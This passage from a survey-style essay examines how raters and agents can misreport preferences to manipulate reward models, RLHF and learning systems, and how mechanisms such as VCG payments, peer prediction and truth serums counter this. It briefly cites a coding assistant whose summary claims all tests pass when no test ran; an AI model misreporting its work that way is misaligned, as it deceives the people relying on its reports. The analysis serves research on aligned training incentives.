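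As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, so that a wide range signals disagreement. They tested it on data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness, using prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts, compared with 13.4% for a model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range. This method exposes disagreement but doesn't make honest reporting each rater's best strategy. It might even give raters a new reason to misreport, since a few of them could lower an answer's score by widening its range.

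### One strategic rater

Newer methods estimate each rater's rewards separately and then combine them by an explicit rule. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two of these methods can also be manipulated. In their first example, the method picks the answer with the highest total reward. Each answer has two features, called brevity and warmth here. Answer a has 0.5 of each, and answer b has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth.

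| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, who wants only brevity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, who wants only warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rater 1, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest reports, *a* wins by 1 to 0.75. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth, *b* wins by 0.75 to 0.5, and her own reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The other method maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. If rater 2 cares equally about both features, the same lie works there too, because it makes rater 1 appear to get nothing from *a*.

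The loss can be far larger. In the paper's worst case, simplified here to round numbers, ten raters each get 1 from answer a and nothing from answer b, while an eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Answer b also has a decorative border, which nobody cares about. The method accepts a weight of up to 10 on any feature, so the eleventh rater falsely reports a weight of 10 on borders. This raises the reported total for b to 10.01, just above the 10 for a, and the method picks b. The true total falls from 10 to 0.01.

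This lie works because one rater can claim to care ten times as much as anyone else. A developer could block it by scaling every rater's weights to the same overall size. But the lie about warmth would still work after the scaling, with b winning by about 0.53 to 0.50.

### What any strategyproof method must give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof training method with k raters has worst-case welfare of at most 1/k of the best achievable. This limit holds no matter how much data the method uses.

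The proof turns a training method into a voting rule. It considers a single prompt with many possible answers and gives each answer its own feature, so that a rater's weights can rank the answers in any order. Each rater gets a value of 1 from her favourite answer, almost 1 from her second choice and almost nothing from the rest. The voting rule picks whichever answer the trained model would give. If the training method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that doesn't use chance must either have a dictator or only ever choose between two answers.

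Suppose one rater is a dictator, so the method always picks her favorite answer. She likes answer 1 best and answer 2 almost as much, while everyone else likes answer 2 best and answer 1 least. The method picks answer 1, for a total value of about 1, when answer 2 would have given about k, the number of raters. If the method can instead only ever choose between two answers, there is a case in which every rater finds both nearly worthless.

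For randomised methods, the proof uses a case in which each rater has a different favourite but all share the same second choice, the compromise. A lottery over dictators always picks somebody's favourite, which has a total value of about 1, and never the compromise, which has a total value of about k. A scheme limited to two answers might include the compromise by luck, but when there are enough possible compromises, at least one of them has almost no chance of being included.

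This part of the proof has a gap because it treats every scheme that uses only one rater's report as a dictatorship. Gibbard's theorem also allows a scheme that picks between that rater's top two answers with equal probability, which would choose the compromise half the time. The bound still seems to hold if the compromise ranks lower, below many answers that are each worth almost 1 to a single rater.

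With 100 raters, the guarantee is only 1% of the best achievable welfare. But the proof uses raters who agree on almost nothing except one excellent compromise, and real groups may be quite different.

### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around their own limit by adding assumptions. Each rater's reward has to be a weighted sum of features that the developer knows. The developer also has to be able to set the average amount of each feature independently of the others, so that the achievable combinations form a box. Their algorithm then has five steps:

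1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own comparisons, by finding the weights that make her choices most probable under the Boltzmann formula.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate, wide enough that it very probably contains the weights she is answering from.
3. Pick one set of weights from within each rater's margin and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible pick and keep all the medians.
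4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Suppose first that the system can read each rater's reported weights exactly. Because the box lets each feature vary independently between a minimum and a maximum, the best policy sets a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, this is a majority vote on each feature. If a rater likes warmth and the median is positive, she already has what she wants. If the median is negative, exaggerating how much she likes warmth doesn't change it, just as answering 24 did not help the third colleague.

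In practice the system has to estimate the weights from noisy choices. If a rater likes warmth only slightly, her estimate may get the wrong sign by chance, and she can make this less likely by exaggerating. Honesty is therefore only approximately the best policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most she can gain by misreporting is

κ √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes. κ is larger when her comparisons reveal little about some of the possible policies. It has to allow for every policy, since a lie could steer the training towards any of them. Halving the limit takes four times as many comparisons. This kind of exaggeration is harmless to the others, because it only helps the system get her sign right.

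With the same simplification, the average welfare that the method loses compared with the best policy is at most

C₁ √(d/k) + C₂ k √(d/n)

The first term arises because the method uses medians, while the best policy depends on averages. The second comes from errors in the estimated weights and grows with the number of raters. Going from 10 raters to 100 cuts the first term by about two-thirds, but to keep the second from growing, each rater has to make 100 times as many comparisons. Both terms are upper limits, so fewer comparisons may be enough.

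The first term shrinks only if the median weight approaches the average as the number of raters grows. It does if the weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4. The average is +1, but the median is −1 however many raters take part, so the method minimises a feature that does more good than harm. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example would also lose out here.

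The box is also a strong assumption. An answer can rarely be both brief and thorough, and when features trade off like this, a rater may again gain by misreporting one feature to get more of another.

A more experimental approach is to train a mechanism while a program searches for profitable lies, and to penalise the mechanism for every gain the program finds. An and Du (2026) review this work, much of it on auctions, in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. They warn that a weak search underestimates the gains from lying, so a mechanism can appear to resist lying in training but fail when agents find better lies.

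### Impact vectors and menus

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside the estimation of preferences and study how to combine them. In their model, a system faces many queries, each a choice between two options. Let α be the difference between the options' features, p the probability that the system picks the first option, and θₙ the weights of person n. The impact of the system is

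ψ = average over queries of (p − ½) α

and person n's welfare, compared with a system that tosses a coin every time, is θₙ · ψ, the sum of each feature's impact times her weight on it.

Suppose a system allocates kidneys and the only query is between two patients. The first would gain 10 more years of life and the second has waited 2 years longer, so α is (10, −2). A system that always picks the first patient has an impact of (5, −1). Someone who values a year of life at 1 and a year of waiting at 3 gets 5 − 3 = 2. If she instead valued a year of waiting at 6, she would get 5 − 6 = −1 and would prefer a coin toss.

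Welfare depends on a model's impact in a simple way, despite its complicated dependence on the model's parameters. Any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can deliver any given impact in the achievable set except those on its edge, which it can approach as closely as the designer likes.

They restate strategyproofness in terms of impacts. A mechanism is strategyproof exactly when each person has a menu of impacts that depends only on the other people's reports, and the mechanism always gives her her favourite from that menu. Because she can't change the menu, an honest report gets her the best impact on it. Conversely, if honesty is always best, her menu can be defined as all the impacts she could bring about by varying her report.

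Suppose the first two of the three colleagues answer 1 and 2, and the third's ideal is 9. With the median, the third can get any setting from 1 to 2, and an honest answer gets her 2, the closest to her ideal. With averaging, she can get any setting from 1 up. An honest answer gets her 4, but she could get 9 by exaggerating.

The menu condition is exact but hard to use, because everyone's menus must be consistent with one another. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that fully describing the strategyproof mechanisms is a long-standing open problem, even for lotteries over a few options, so they study simpler families.

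### Voting on one query at a time

In one family of rules, each person votes on each query for the option she would choose, and the votes on that query set the probability of each option. An extra vote for an option must never make it less likely, and an option that everyone votes for must be chosen. Majority voting on every query is an example. All these rules are strategyproof because a person's welfare is a sum over queries, her vote on one query affects only that query, and a false vote can only make her less preferred option more likely.

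Random dictatorship belongs to this family too. The system can draw a new person for each query and do what she would do. One model with suitably random answers can match the average impact of this procedure, either exactly or as closely as the designer wants, so the system doesn't need to store a separate model of each person. The odds of drawing each person must not depend on what anyone reports.

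Pooled RLHF is close to random dictatorship. If the mix of queries is the same in use as in training, the system has the same impact as one that answers each query by picking a rater at random and copying her choice. If raters always choose what they prefer, this is a vote on each query and they have no reason to lie. But if they follow the Boltzmann formula, they gain by exaggerating. With β = 1, a rater who answers as though a utility difference of 1 were 3 chooses her preferred option 95% of the time instead of 73%. This nearly doubles her influence on the outcome, from 23 percentage points above an even chance to 45. More exaggeration always helps a little more, so there is no best report.

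A rater who always chooses what she prefers can gain by lying in the Borda example but not in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, because the two systems do different things after training. In the Borda example, the system picks one answer out of four. The rater can safely vote falsely against A in comparisons with C and D, because these votes affect her only by lowering A's score. In the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the system will have to choose between A and C, and a false vote makes it more likely to pick the one she likes less. A chatbot is probably closer to the Borda example, because it writes one answer out of countless possible ones and its training pushes it towards those with the highest scores.

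### Why the impossibility theorems do not apply

Random dictatorship uses chance, which Gibbard's first theorem excludes and his later ones allow. Majority voting on every query needs another explanation, because it uses no chance, has no dictator and can produce many different combinations of decisions.

It escapes because the model restricts preferences. When utilities are weighted sums, a person's preference on one query never depends on the outcome of another. This excludes someone who cares most that the system treats similar patients alike, because her best vote on one patient depends on the outcomes of the other votes.

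Avoiding the impossibility result also requires each query to have only two options. If a query offered three answers, each with its own feature, weighted sums could rank them in any order, and the impossibility result would apply again. The 1/k proof uses this kind of query. The positive results therefore suit decisions with only two options, such as which of two patients gets a kidney, better than open-ended writing.

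### The price in welfare

These voting rules are safe from exaggeration because they ignore how strongly people feel, but this can lower total welfare. Suppose nine people prefer option A by 1 each and a tenth prefers B by 12. Compared with tossing a coin, always choosing B raises total welfare by 1.5. Random dictatorship picks A nine times out of ten and lowers it by 1.2, while majority voting always picks A and lowers it by 1.5. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare.

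To see how it does with real preferences, they took people's choices from four existing datasets, estimated each person's weights, and calculated the welfare under random dictatorship with equal odds. The table also shows the average gap between the shares of people on the majority and minority sides of a query, and how often the estimated weights predicted choices that the researchers had held back:

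| Choices about | Majority's average lead | Welfare lost | Held-back choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses in the data are much smaller than the worst cases. For the 2,387 people in the chatbot data, a guarantee of 1/k would be about 0.04% of the best welfare, but random dictatorship kept 74%. Random dictatorship loses less where people agree more, and in the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things to different degrees.

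The trolley figure is the least reliable. On the held-back choices, the estimated probabilities were less accurate than a constant guess of 50% by a standard measure, so some of the apparent disagreement may be noise. The assumption that utilities are weighted sums seems less of a problem. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features, ignoring those features reduced welfare by at most 4.0% in any dataset.

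The calculation measures how much welfare is lost by using a strategyproof rule, but not how much is saved by removing the incentive to lie. The people in these datasets had little reason to lie, and nobody used their answers to run a competing system that rewarded exaggeration. If people would have been honest anyway, a developer who chose random dictatorship for the chatbot would have given up 26% of the welfare without any benefit. But if many would have exaggerated, maximising their reported welfare might have lost more than that.

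Averages also hide how losses are distributed. In the chatbot data, random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose setting a floor under each person's welfare and maximising the total subject to that. This in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. They do not show that the floors are strategyproof, and a person who knew the rule could try to gain influence by claiming the system was hurting her.

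## Payments and peer scoring for truthful answers

Three people have to choose between options A and B. A is worth $5 more than B to the first person, $3 less to the second and $4 less to the third. B is better by $2 in total, so a system that maximises total value picks B. If the first person claims that A is worth $8 more to her, A wins, and she gains $5 while the others lose $7. Majority voting would remove her reason to lie, but it ignores how strongly people feel. A system that charges people for their influence on the outcome can remove that reason and still take the strength of their preferences into account.

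The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person the value that the others lose because of her report. If the first person lies, she pays $7 for something worth $5 to her. If she is honest, B wins and she pays nothing, which leaves her $2 better off than lying would. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) dates the work the rule is named after to 1961–1973.

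If vⱼ(x) is the value that person j reports for option x, and x* is the option the system picks, person i pays

max over x of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*)

The first term is the most value the others could have had without her, and the second is the value they get from x*. After paying, she is left with her own value for x*, plus the others' reported value for x*, minus a term that her report cannot change. If she reports honestly, the system chooses x* to maximise this sum, so the rule is strategyproof.

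### Where the VCG rule breaks

The rule requires payments and assumes that each person's utility is the value of the outcome minus what she pays. That assumption fails for people who are short of cash. The low-income students who would gain most from hearing about the Pell Grant may be unable to pay what the advice is worth to them. If they report only what they can afford, the system will underestimate their gain.

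The system must also decide who receives the payments. When all three people are honest, the second pays $1 and the third pays $2, the amounts by which A would have won without each of them. Suppose the system splits this $3 equally among the three. The first person can then falsely claim that A is worth $6 more to her than B. B still wins, but the others now pay $2 and $3, and her share rises from $1 to $1.67. A company can avoid the problem by keeping the money, but a group of colleagues may not want to give it to an outsider. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes payments that add up to zero for agents who train a model together without a central server. With these payments, an incentive to cheat may exist early on, but it shrinks to zero over time.

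Collusion is a more serious problem. Suppose two people value A at $1 more than B and a third values B at $100 more than A. If the first two each claim $101, A wins. Neither pays anything, because A would have won with only the other's claim.

The rule also assumes that people know their own values. Suppose a developer values an assistant's change to a program at $4 because she read in the summary that all tests pass. A colleague has read the log and knows that no test ran, but he rarely uses the program, so the change costs him only $1. Both report honestly, and the system adopts the change because the reports sum to +$3. The developer might have valued it at −$6 if she had seen the log. The colleague can't pass on what he knows by reporting his own value. If his report could lower the system's estimate of her value, it would also change the loss he has to pay for, and the argument for honesty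 would fail.

### Paying to influence a language model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the rule to a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports a reward function and its number of members. Training maximises the groups' total reported reward minus a penalty for differing from the initial model.

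Without payments, honesty is rarely the best policy. If a group gets some reward from every answer but likes some more than others, it can always gain by understating its reward for its least favourite. For example, suppose there are two possible answers, the initial model gives each half the time, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Group 1 gets rewards of 1 and 0.5 from the two answers, and group 2 gets 0 and 1. Each group has one member. If group 2 is honest, group 1 faces this choice:

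| Group 1 reports | Chance of answer 1 | Value to group 1 | VCG payment | Value minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (honest) | 38% | 0.689 | 0.028 | 0.661 |
| 1 and 0 (lie) | 50% | 0.750 | 0.120 | 0.630 |

The lie gets group 1 a better model, but the extra payment exceeds the gain. The payment follows the VCG formula, with the training penalty counted alongside the other groups' rewards. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common penalties including this one, any other strategyproof payment rule for the same training differs only by an amount that the group's own report cannot affect.

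To calculate a group's payment, the company has to know what the model would have been like without that group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. The company could instead compare the final model with versions saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but no longer guarantees honesty. It could also stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may require the company to pay some groups. If no reported reward is off by more than ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward function.

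Sun and colleagues tried the rule on Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, with one simulated group that wanted harmless answers and another that wanted funny ones. A second test used two measures of summary quality. Groups could overstate their size or exaggerate how much they disagreed with the other group. Both lies improved the model for the liar, but the payments more than cancelled the gain. The tests covered only these two kinds of lie and involved no human decisions, so they mostly confirm the theorem. The payments also don't work for every objective, such as maximising the reward of the worst-off group, which isn't a sum of the groups' rewards.

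Few people could write down a reward function in dollars. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate values from pairwise choices instead. In their example, a grid operator pays households to shift their electricity use. The operator asks each household K questions, such as which of two schedules it prefers, fits a cost function to the answers using the Boltzmann formula, and then calculates the VCG payments. Ignoring logarithms, the most a household can gain by lying is proportional to d/√K, where d is the number of features in the cost function. The method assumes that the operator knows β, which measures how reliably a household chooses the option it prefers. If the operator has the wrong β, it may mistake careless answers for low costs and ask a household to shift too much of its use.

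The auction in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) lets advertisers compete to influence a chatbot's replies. Its payments keep honesty optimal for advertisers even if the computation stops before finding the best reply, which avoids the trade-off between computation and honesty that Sun and colleagues face. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and Kong, 2024) proposes a truthful rule for raters who state their opinions as probabilities.

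Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. That seems right for ordinary users, who won't pay to give feedback such as a thumbs-up. Payments are more practical for hospitals or advertisers that already buy a service.

### Scoring beliefs against the facts

A learner that wants to correct for a rater's mistaken beliefs has to find out what she believes. If someone will later discover the truth, the learner can pay her with a proper scoring rule, under which her honest probability gives her the highest expected score. The quadratic rule scores a reported probability q as

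1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens

1 − q² if it does not

If an agent believes an event has probability p and reports q, her expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)², which is highest at q = p. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that a change will pass its tests. Her expected score is 0.84 if she reports 80%, 0.83 if she reports 70% and 0.80 if she reports 60%. Someone has to run the tests before her actual score can be calculated.

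Risk-averse people may still move their answers towards 50% to make their pay more predictable. The binarized scoring rule addresses this by using the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize, so a score of 0.84 gives an 84% chance. Anyone who wants the highest overall chance of winning should answer honestly, however much she dislikes risk.

A system can reward truthful reports with influence instead of money. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) study drivers who report on traffic to a navigation service. The service trains its model on a weighted average of the reports, later checks them against road sensors, and gives more weight to drivers who were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that drivers who want influence will report honestly. They also prove that the service's total extra loss, compared with following the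 most accurate driver from the start, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. If the service used the median instead, the average might not shrink, because the median ignores drivers' past accuracy. For example, if an accurate driver keeps reporting 90% and two inaccurate ones keep reporting 30% and 40%, the median stays at 40%.

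### Scoring answers against other answers

No sensor can measure whether a chatbot's explanation was clear. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that comparisons of answers usually have no true label because raters can legitimately disagree. It also warns that unmonitored raters will save effort by answering at random.

Peer prediction scores a rater's answer by how well it predicts someone else's. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, cites a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues for the idea. Suppose half of all explanations are good, 90% of raters like a good one and 30% like a bad one. By Bayes' rule, a rater who liked an explanation should expect another rater to like it with probability 75%, and one who disliked it should expect 37.5%. The system turns her answer into the matching prediction and applies the quadratic rule to a randomly chosen peer's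 answer:

| Her answer | Score if the peer likes it | Score if the peer dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| "Like" (75%) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| "Dislike" (37.5%) | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Suppose a rater's peer is honest. If she disliked the explanation, her expected score is 0.77 for saying so and 0.63 for pretending to like it. If she liked it, her expected score is 0.81 for honesty and 0.67 for lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, though the rule isn't strategyproof because it relies on the peer being honest. The payment must also outweigh any stake she has in the result. Honesty raises her expected score by 0.14, so if a lie would earn her $5 elsewhere, each point has to be worth at least $36.

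*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) uses such scores to get AI agents to reveal their capabilities and preferences. In an example with two types of agent, one type has an expected score of 5/9 if it reports its type truthfully and 1/3 if it lies. Scaling the score by any positive number is enough to encourage truthful reporting in this example, because a separate payment cancels the agent's preference about which action to take. The designer has to know that preference to set the payment.

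However, it is also an equilibrium for every rater to answer "like" without reading anything. Each rater then scores 0.94, more than an honest rater can expect, and no one can gain by switching, since "dislike" would score only 0.61. Always answering "dislike" is another equilibrium. These are called uninformative equilibria because the answers provide no information about the explanations.

Later designs compare agreement across several items. A rater gains 1 point if she and her peer agree about the same explanation, and loses 1 point if her answer about one explanation matches the peer's answer about a different one. In the example, honest raters agree 70% of the time about the same explanation and 52% of the time about different ones, so they average 0.18. Raters who always say "like" agree every time in both cases and average 0, as do those who answer at random. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source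 LLM Summaries* (2025) proves a similar guarantee for sources that feed a language model's summaries. In the limit, honesty does at least as well as any other strategy and strictly better than any that ignores what the source knows.

Raters can still agree on the wrong thing. Suppose half the explanations are long, and all raters say "like" to the long ones and "dislike" to the short ones. Two raters then always agree about the same explanation and agree half the time about different ones, so they score 0.5, well above the 0.18 they would get for answering honestly.

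Raters who share a limited view can also make misreporting pay off for a better-informed rater, without anyone planning to cheat. Suppose most raters of a coding assistant read only its summary, "All tests pass", but one opens the log and sees that no test ran. She is 95% sure that her peer will like the work. Under the scores in the table, she expects to score 0.62 if she honestly reports "dislike" and 0.91 if she reports "like". Peer prediction assumes that raters with the same opinion have the same expectations about others' opinions, but her extra information breaks this assumption.

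### The Bayesian truth serum

In the example, the system had to know the 75% and 37.5% in advance. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for two things: her own answer, and a prediction of how many people will give each answer. If she gives answer k and predicts a share yⱼ for each answer j, her score is

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

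Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions, with a weight α above zero.

This favours honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do. In the same example, when a large crowd of honest raters judges a bad explanation, 70% dislike it, but the average prediction for "dislike" is only 47.5%, so that answer scores ln(0.70 / 0.475) = 0.39. The other 30% like it, but the average prediction for "like" is 46.2%, so that answer scores ln(0.30 / 0.462) = −0.43. A rater who disliked an explanation can't be sure that it is bad, but averaging over the chances that it is good or bad, she expects 0.21 from the first part if she is honest and −0.35 if she lies.

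If everyone says "like" and predicts that everyone will, all the scores are 0. This uninformative equilibrium still exists with α = 0.5, but it no longer gives raters higher scores than honest rating, which averages about 0.07 in this example.

The Bayesian truth serum can also reward raters who know more than the crowd, but only if the crowd underestimates how common their answer is. Suppose 5% of raters open the log, dislike the work and correctly predict that only 5% will say so. If the other 95% predict that 1% will dislike it, "dislike" earns about 1.5 and "like" slightly less than 0. If the others instead predict 10%, because they assume some people always complain, "dislike" earns −0.7.

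Developers have begun to use these scores as training rewards for language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium if all the models share the same prior beliefs, though it notes that models may learn from different data. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a small-group version of the truth serum to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear. It also considers a related rule, the Peer Truth Serum, which provides no training signal when all the answers in a group agree, even if they all flatter the user. Training hard for high scores may also lead models to high-scoring kinds of agreement that human raters would overlook.

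### Whether people respond as predicted

All these rules depend on people seeing what is good for them. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, a standard way to measure what an object is worth to someone, is a simple test of this. A seller names the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If it is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the object. As in VCG, her report affects whether she trades but not the price she gets, so she should name her true value.

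Suppose the object is a card that the experimenter will redeem for $2. The seller should name $2. If she asks for $3 and the draw is $2.50, she keeps the card and misses out on 50 cents. But if the draw is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $4, asking for $3 costs her only 12.5 cents on average, so she may not learn much from experience.

In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) tested people whose preference they already knew, and the procedure failed to recover it. They attribute this to participants misunderstanding the task. Many seem to have treated it as an auction in which they would receive the price they named, so they had reason to ask for more. An economist who took their answers at face value would have mistaken this confusion for a preference. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak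 mechanism in inexperienced subjects*.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized scoring rule on students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters picked a red or a blue urn at random, told the students the odds, and asked how likely it was to be the red one. The prize was $8. A student told that the chance was 8 in 10 only had to answer 80%. All the students heard that honesty gave them the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 got different amounts of further information:

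| Further information | False answers, all odds | False answers, uneven odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| How the prize draw works, without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Exact chances of winning for each answer | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Showing people the incentives for honesty nearly doubled the rate of false answers. When the odds were uneven, most of the false answers in the group given exact chances were shifted towards 50%. This may be because such a shift lowers the overall chance of winning only slightly and raises it if the less likely urn comes up. A student who answers 70% when the true chance of red is 80% cuts her chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red but raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. Overall she loses one percentage point, worth 8 cents. Some students wrote that they chose 50% because it guaranteed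 a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who gave false answers. The calculator helped somewhat, which suggests that trouble combining the probabilities was part of the cause.

The distortion can change a study's conclusions, as Danz and colleagues found when they repeated an experiment on gender and competition. When participants weren't told the exact chances, men's stated probability of winning a tournament was 15 percentage points higher than that of women who performed equally well. When participants were told, the gap fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

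Supporters of scoring rules can reply that a flawed rule may still be the best available. Danz and colleagues themselves cite earlier experiments in which rules that reward honesty did better than payments that don't, which in turn did better than no payment, and others in which the binarized rule beat the quadratic one. Supporters could also argue that incentives matter more when people have to work out what they believe, since copying a stated probability takes no effort. Danz and colleagues checked this by also asking for estimates after students had seen balls drawn from the urn. With the exact chances on display, 33% of these estimates were more than 15 points off, compared with 25–28% in most of the other groups. The effect was smaller here, but the incentives still didn't help.

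Later work mostly supports the original finding. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) reports that it holds across different settings and tasks. *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* (Christina Sun, 2022) finds that revealing the incentives also increased false answers when the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure was used for beliefs. Participants spent as long on the tasks whether or not they saw the incentives, so laziness is an unlikely explanation. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) reviews such experiments and concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful answers.

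One obvious fix is to tell people that honesty pays without showing them the numbers. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this because the answers then depend on trust in the experimenter, and the incentives themselves have little effect. The fix may also stop working in a system that people use repeatedly. One group of students started without the numbers but saw their chances of winning after each round, and their rate of false answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

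## Theory: agents who mislead a learner over many rounds

A company sells monthly licences for a coding assistant. It knows that a month is worth either $10 or $6 to a new customer, with equal probability, and it expects to deal with her for two months. It charges $9 for the first. If she buys, it concludes that a month is worth $10 to her and charges $10 for the second. If she refuses, it charges $6. (She buys whenever the price is no higher than her value.)

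Suppose a month is worth $10 to her. If she buys at $9, she gains $1 now and nothing next month. If she refuses, she gives up that dollar but gains $4 next month. A customer who thinks ahead will therefore refuse, and the company will take her for someone who values the product at $6. The company's average revenue over the two months is:

| Prices | Customer thinks only of this month | Customer cares equally about both months |
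|---|---|---|
| $9, then $10 or $6 | $12.50 | $6 |
| $6 both times | $12 | $12 |

With a patient customer, the company would earn twice as much by charging $6 from the start and learning nothing.

Each sale is strategyproof on its own, since a customer gains nothing that month by refusing a price below her value. She misleads the company only because it uses her answer to set next month's price. Similarly, some people avoid clicking on a video so that a recommender won't show them more like it.

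The outcome depends on how much she cares about the future. If she weights next month's gains by γ, she will buy in the first month only at a price of 10 − 4γ dollars or less. If the company charges that price, and then $10 or $6 as before, it earns 13 − 2γ dollars on average, which is more than $12 only if γ is below 0.5.

### Followers who imitate someone else

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, which may involve chance, and a follower sees the strategy and responds. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can infer them by trying different strategies and observing the responses. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies followers who respond as a different type of follower would.

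In their main example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. When black-market prices favour the wildlife in area 1, the poacher is of type A. Otherwise he is of type B. The ranger thinks the types equally likely. The payoffs are:

| Ranger patrols | Poacher attacks | Ranger | Poacher, type A | Poacher, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
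| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. If he attacks area 1, the ranger gets ¾ − ¼ = 0.5. Against type B, the ranger should patrol each area half the time and gets 0. (The model lets the ranger settle the poacher's ties, because a tiny change in the patrols would do so.)

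A type A poacher can do better by responding to every patrol plan as type B would. The ranger then patrols evenly, and the poacher's expected payoff from attacking area 1 is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 3 = 1. The ranger gets 0 against both types, whereas honest responses would have given an average of 0.25.

The ranger can deter impostors by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time whenever the poacher acts like type B. A real type B then attacks area 2. An impostor must also attack area 2 to keep up the act, but it is worth only ½ × ⅓ − ½ = −⅓ to him, so he prefers to be honest. The ranger averages 0.2475, nearly as much as if nobody could lie. Using the best single patrol plan regardless of the poacher's type would have given 0.

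A leader who ignores deception can lose almost all of its potential payoff. In another game in the same work, the leader can earn 1 from type B followers and only a tiny amount ε from type A. All followers prefer the strategy that the leader reserves for type A, so type B followers imitate type A and the leader earns ε from everyone. The leader would have earned 0.5 on average by using the other strategy for everyone.

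A follower's deception sometimes helps the leader too. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they betray each other, but each gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. A follower who consistently acts as if he enjoyed mutual cooperation can persuade the leader to commit to cooperating, which leaves both better off than if they betrayed each other.

Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find the leader's best policy in general, or even guarantee a meaningful fraction of the best result. Without deception the problem is easy, because the leader can solve it for each type separately. With deception, it is still tractable if the leader may choose among strategies at random and must make honesty every type's best choice.

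### Computing the best lie

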